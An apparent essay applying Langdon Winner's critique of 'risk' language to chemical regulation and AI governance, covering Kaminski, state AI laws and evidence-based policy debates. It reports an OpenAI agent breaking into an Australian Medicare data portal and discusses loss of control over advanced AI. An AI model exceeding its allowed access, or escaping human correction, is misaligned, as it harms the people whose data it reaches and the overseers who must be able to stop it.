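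In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban under the clause on the sweetener saccharin, which caused tumours in rats. Millions of dieters and diabetics used saccharin, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Nobody needed the language of risk to bring saccharin's benefits into the decision. Saccharin had been on sale for decades, so the episode also supports Winner's view that people judge new limits by what they are used to.

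### Cautious assumptions

Some critics complained that risk assessment was biased against industry. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), Richard Belzer, an economist at the White House budget office, argued that federal agencies exaggerated the danger of cancer by relying on "conservative" assumptions, meaning ones that overstate a risk. Agencies often chose the species, strain and sex of animal that had developed the most tumours. Researchers gave these animals the highest dose they could tolerate. To convert the result to people, the EPA usually scaled by surface area instead of body weight, which made the estimate seven to twelve times higher. Belzer thought these choices together could overstate the risk to an average person by several orders of magnitude.

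Assessors also had to choose a mathematical curve to estimate the effects of low factory doses from those of high laboratory doses. For the metal cadmium, the workplace safety agency tried five. Near the proposed limit, two predicted about one extra cancer per 1,000 workers and two predicted practically none, and Belzer says nobody had a biological reason to prefer any of the five. He also describes the EPA's decision to ban Alar, a chemical used on apples. One animal test showed tumours and three good ones did not, but the positive test prevailed. He concludes that after one positive result the burden of proof moves to those who say there is no effect, who can never prove it.

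Finkel, a fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, had defended some of this caution in 1989. He pointed out that assessors also left out dangers. They usually ignored the fumes people breathe when they take a hot shower in contaminated water, and they assumed that people vary as little as laboratory rats. For about two dozen substances with good data on both animals and people, one group of researchers found that the cautious estimates agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancers seen in people. Finkel wanted agencies to publish the whole range of possible values so that officials could choose openly how cautious to be.

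If Belzer is even partly right, risk assessment has no fixed tendency to favour industry. Assessors have to make assumptions, and for many years federal agencies made protective ones. But each assumption gave a company's experts something to dispute, so an agency could overestimate a danger and still take years to act on it.

### The poker game

Winner compares an environmentalist who joins the debate about risk to a newcomer in Las Vegas who is enticed into a poker game with a stacked deck. The newcomer has to bet things precious to him, with little prospect of winning. It won't comfort him much to learn that the deck was stacked by chance, or that hard work and ingenuity might improve his odds somewhat. Winner thinks people who want looser rules for nuclear power or industrial pollution should be glad to play, but he advises the conservationist David Brower and the consumer advocate Ralph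 Nader to "think twice" before they make risk an important part of their positions.

The gambling comparison is imperfect because a newcomer who leaves the table keeps his money, while people who live beside a factory already have their health at risk. An agency will set a limit whether or not they take part, and if they stay away it will hear mostly from the company. Winner wants them to argue about pollution and justice instead of risk, but that works only where the law lets officials decide on such grounds. After the benzene ruling, a union that wanted a stricter limit on a workplace chemical needed evidence of significant risk.

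Shrader-Frechette, whom Winner thanks for comments on the manuscript, would rather change the method. In *Risk and Rationality* she seeks a middle way between companies that call the public ignorant and activists who see only oppression. She argues that laypeople are often more rational about public dangers than experts and governments have recognised. She wants assessors to look beyond the probability of death to factors such as how fairly a danger is distributed. According to Fjelland, she also wanted researchers to reverse their usual preference when serious harm is possible, and risk a false alarm rather than miss a real danger. In the invented town, that would mean acting on 12 defects against 6.

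Slovic, too, compares risk to a game, but he thinks the players should settle the rules together for each problem. In "Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science" (1999), he argues that whoever controls the definition of risk controls the solution. His example is American coal mines between 1950 and 1970, where accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply while deaths per employee rose slightly. Whether the mines became safer depends on the measure. A mine owner would have reason to prefer the first measure and a union the second, and Slovic wants people on both sides to help choose.

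This assumes that officials will let them. The residents of Love Canal helped the health department collect its data, ran their own survey and found their own scientist. Hundreds of families were still waiting to move in May 1980, when their neighbours locked two officials in an office.

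## Questions that risk leaves out, and the case of AI

Winner would object to a debate about risk even if the rules of evidence were fair to critics of industry. He thinks such a debate crowds out questions that have nothing to do with the chance of injury.

Winner says that arguments about safety took up most of the public debate over nuclear power, although many of the interesting social problems had nothing to do with risk as such. The chapter doesn't list these problems, but Winner raises two elsewhere in the book that would remain even if reactors never leaked. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", he considers whether a country that ran its reactors on recycled plutonium would have to spy on its citizens to protect the fuel from thieves. In the last chapter, he visits the Diablo Canyon plant, on the stretch of California coast where he grew up, and concludes that nobody should have built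 it there, whatever the calculations of risk and benefit showed.

Winner gives no evidence of how much of the nuclear debate was about safety, and Americans also argued about cost. Nuclear power also fits badly with his view that the burden of proof falls on critics. As the law professor Margot Kaminski notes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), American regulators don't let a reactor operate until they are satisfied that it is safe enough. But she also cites a finding that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to consider terrorist attacks because it couldn't quantify them, which supports Winner.

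Winner would treat dangerous jobs as a matter of social justice. He advises people who share that concern not to expect much help from risk analysis, or even from comparing the air in executive offices with the air in factories. This advice aged badly. A year after his book came out, the United Church of Christ published *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), which found that race predicted the location of commercial waste sites better than income did. Many people had already suspected this, but the figures helped build a national movement for environmental justice. The study counted sites and didn't estimate illnesses, so it wasn't a risk assessment, but it was the kind of measurement that Winner expected to add little.

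Winner's third case is genetic engineering. He accepted the word "risk" for the danger of a microbe escaping from a laboratory, but he feared that people would also apply it to the much larger question of what it means to take control of human evolution. He imagined officials adopting a rule that approved any new genetic configuration for "speedy implementation" unless someone could show a substantial, quantifiable risk. The developer wouldn't have to show that anyone needed the product. Someone who thought that parents shouldn't choose their children's traits would have no standing to object, because that objection isn't about the probability of an injury.

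No such rule came to govern human embryo editing. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The second condition raises the kind of question that Winner expected people to forget.

American officials came closer to Winner's imagined rule when they drafted guidance on AI. In a draft framework of January 2020, the White House budget office told agencies to decide which risks were acceptable and which might lead to unacceptable harm, or to harm "that has expected costs greater than expected benefits". Budish (2021), who quotes the draft in *AI's Risky Business*, complains that it didn't explain what "risk" meant.

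### Kaminski on regulating AI as a risk

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have converged on risk regulation for AI, and Kaminski argues that this is a choice with consequences. She draws the same contrast between danger and risk as Winner. She doesn't cite him, but she cites Jasanoff's article on the language of risk, which draws on his chapter.

Winner expects talk of risk to favour industry, but in one of her examples it moves the blame from a worker to a company. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose phone had been streaming a video. Anyone who asks what made a crash likely will look at Uber instead. The company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, even though people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention.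 It had also overridden Volvo's automatic brakes, which Volvo's tests suggested would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20.

Kaminski points out that the same analysis assumes self-driving cars will be on the roads and will kill some people. She sees this in most regulation of AI risks, where officials try to fix a system so that companies can use it and seldom ask whether anyone should. One example is NarxCare, a program that scores American patients for their risk of abusing opioids. Researchers found that programs of this kind often wrongly flag cancer patients as drug-seekers because these patients see several specialists. Kaminski says few people seriously propose to stop using such programs, even though they may not work. Companies can choose to drop a system, as Amazon did with a recruitment program after its engineers noticed that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

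Risk regulation also works best on harms that people can measure. A developer can test how often a system recommends the wrong dose of medicine, but there is no agreed measure of lost dignity, and experts disagree about what makes a decision fair. If a law requires companies to reduce unfairness, somebody has to choose a definition of fairness. Kaminski worries that companies and private standards bodies will make these political choices and present them as technical ones.

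Measurement can also expose an injustice, as it did with the waste sites. One algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, relying on cost cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half. Detecting this required data on many patients.

Kaminski distinguishes four models of risk regulation:

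- **Quantitative assessment**, which American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s, usually weighs measured harms against costs.
- **Democratic oversight**, as under the National Environmental Policy Act, makes an assessment public before a project begins so that people can argue about it.
- **Allocation by risk**, which spread from a British government report of 2005, sorts firms or activities into levels so that inspectors can concentrate on the worst. The European Union's AI Act descends from this model.
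- **Enterprise risk management** is what companies do internally to limit their own losses. The US standards agency NIST follows it in its voluntary framework for AI.

Winner's chapter is mainly about quantitative assessment. Most of the AI rules that Kaminski examined either sort systems by risk or leave the assessment to companies, so the public would see little of the results. Only a bill in Washington state would have let the public comment on an assessment before officials approved it. Kaminski favors more public involvement, but she warns that constant consultation could wear out the communities that AI harms most.

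Kaminski also names tools that lawmakers have neglected. Conditional licensing would allow a company to use a system only in certain settings or with certain safeguards. Liability would compensate people injured by a system, and regulators would learn from each court case. Design mandates would require particular features in the system.

Still, she doesn't want to abandon risk regulation. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn why, and proving the reason in court would require expensive experts. Some harms are small for each person but large in total, and others take years to appear. A rule that applies before a system is released can protect everyone by changing the system's design.

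She writes in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that choosing risk regulation means choosing to develop and use AI in the first place. That is too sweeping, because her own definition of risk regulation includes licences and bans, such as the Delaney clause on food additives. Her claim does fit the lighter version that most lawmakers have chosen for AI.

State legislators often make the same choice. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees, found that the committees frequently presented AI as unavoidable and revolutionary, which left only its risks to manage. Their remedy for biased algorithms was to require risk assessments. The study criticises them for treating harms as individual and missing the wider system, whereas Kaminski thinks risk regulation focuses on whole populations and neglects individuals. Both could be right about different rules, but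 then what a rule overlooks depends on who writes it as well as on the word "risk".

Budish thinks the word "risk" can cover much of what Winner thought it left out. Officials can calculate risks, or they can use public discussion to decide which risks matter and how much. He prefers discussion for AI because the hardest questions are about people, such as what is fair and how much efficiency to give up for fairness. He expects resistance from programmers, who need definite rules to write code, and from policymakers who want rules that programmers can follow.

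### Break-ins, runaway systems and data centres

Writers on AI have used Winner's other work. Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, applies his theory that technologies have politics built into them. In *Beyond the Triplet*, the Colorado State University engineers Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) take up the chapter on risk itself, which they cite from the second edition. Their main illustration is AI. They argue that when nobody knows what a system will do, calling it a "risk" can lead to long analyses that leave the hazard in place. They also suspect that "ethics watchdogs" in the AI industry can make a company look careful while the danger continues.

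Troxell and colleagues are less clear about the burden of proof. They say, as Winner does, that it falls on whoever calls a risk unacceptable. But they then say that it shifts to "the proof of safety", which would normally restrain the company. They also want to widen risk assessment to include values that nobody can quantify, while Winner would rather define the issue another way.

Winner's chapter distinguishes harm that has already happened, deep uncertainty, and issues better described in terms other than risk. These distinctions carry over fairly easily to AI, although Troxell and colleagues don't sort AI cases this way and the chapter is too old to do so.

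In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By Winner's standard this is a break-in, and people can ask, without estimating any probabilities, who allowed it and why the government learned of it so late. But preventing the next one depends on how often agents do such things and in what circumstances, so it calls for something like risk assessment.

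Loss of control is the possibility that people will become unable to correct or stop an advanced AI system. *TASRA* (2023), a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, traces this worry from Samuel Butler's 1863 fiction through the computer scientists Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. It also covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible, which are hard to describe as one company's pollution. There are no past cases of a lasting loss of control from which to calculate the odds, so Winner could accept the word "risk" here, as he did for the escaped microbe. His argument about genetic engineering would then apply too. Whether people should hand so much power to machines is a separate question, and it would remain even if the machines worked exactly as their makers intended.

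The disputes over data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, are mostly about other things. On 3 November 2026 Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure". The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects". Opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

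This is close to what Winner recommended, and it worked. But these voters had a direct say over building in their own area, whereas people who worry about a distant company's AI model have no such say over its training. The results therefore can't show how much the choice of words mattered.

### Who has to prove it now

An American company can generally release a new AI model without first proving to a regulator that it is safe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law focuses on "catastrophic risk", defined partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Lost privacy and unfair decisions fall outside that definition. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500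 million in annual revenue. They will also have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explained in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

When companies publish their safety frameworks, outsiders can criticise them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the South Korean company NAVER 25% for its coverage of known risks and recommended that it consult the research. But a low score doesn't stop a company from putting a model on the market.

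Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). If tests of a new model were inconclusive, a developer in California could publish its framework and release the model, whereas under Schiff's bill it might have to wait. But if the regulator had to approve every model unless somebody demonstrated a substantial, measurable risk, the bill would create the rule that Winner feared for genetic engineering. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is one of the tools that Kaminski found missing. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

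Researchers disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should demand. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks. They pointed out that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. Winner made much the same complaint about scientific caution. But he advised critics to stay out of debates about risk, while Casper and his co-authors want governments to produce the missing evidence. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help people identify and study the dangers of AI.

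In "Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and co-authors defended the phrase these critics distrust. They argued that policy should follow scientific understanding, not hype, but should also speed up the search for evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release. The two groups therefore agree on much of what to do first and differ mainly in emphasis, with Casper and his co-authors more worried about delay. If the evidence is still poor when a model is ready, who bears the burden of proof will decide whether the company can release it.

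### Critics who choose the word

Winner's argument fits AI least well here, because many of the people who want strict limits on AI chose the language of risk themselves. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

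Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, also uses "risk" to argue for more regulation. He says companies have little reason to prevent harms that spread across society, because other people suffer them. He wants regulators to prepare for rare catastrophes, which the COVID-19 pandemic showed are harmful to ignore. He criticises proposals such as the AI Act for focusing on immediate risks.

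These critics have a good reason to speak of risk, because nobody can point to an extinction that hasn't happened in the way that the residents of Love Canal could point to chemicals in their basements. The word also seems to have lost much of its association with gambling in discussions of AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute complains that writers on AI mix up "risk", "harm" and "hazard", and gives the example of a Google DeepMind paper that uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. NAVER describes loss of control as a risk of "severe disempowerment of the human species", which doesn't suggest a gamble taken in the hope of gain. Yet NAVER continues to develop AI while it looks for signs of alarm, so using such frightening language doesn't necessarily commit a company to stopping.

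Winner's worry that talk of risk narrows debate fits AI better than his worry about the word "risk" itself. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* criticises some approaches to AI risk for concentrating on technical systems, and often just on the model, even though technical tests alone can't deal with real-world harm. *AI Safety* (2024) goes further, calling the narrow debate about safety "too risky for humanity" and arguing that a shallow idea of safety could let companies and governments pass off harmful systems as "safe AI". Its examples include racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and apps that keep gig workers' pay low. Such systems can cause harm while under perfect control and doing exactly what their owners want.
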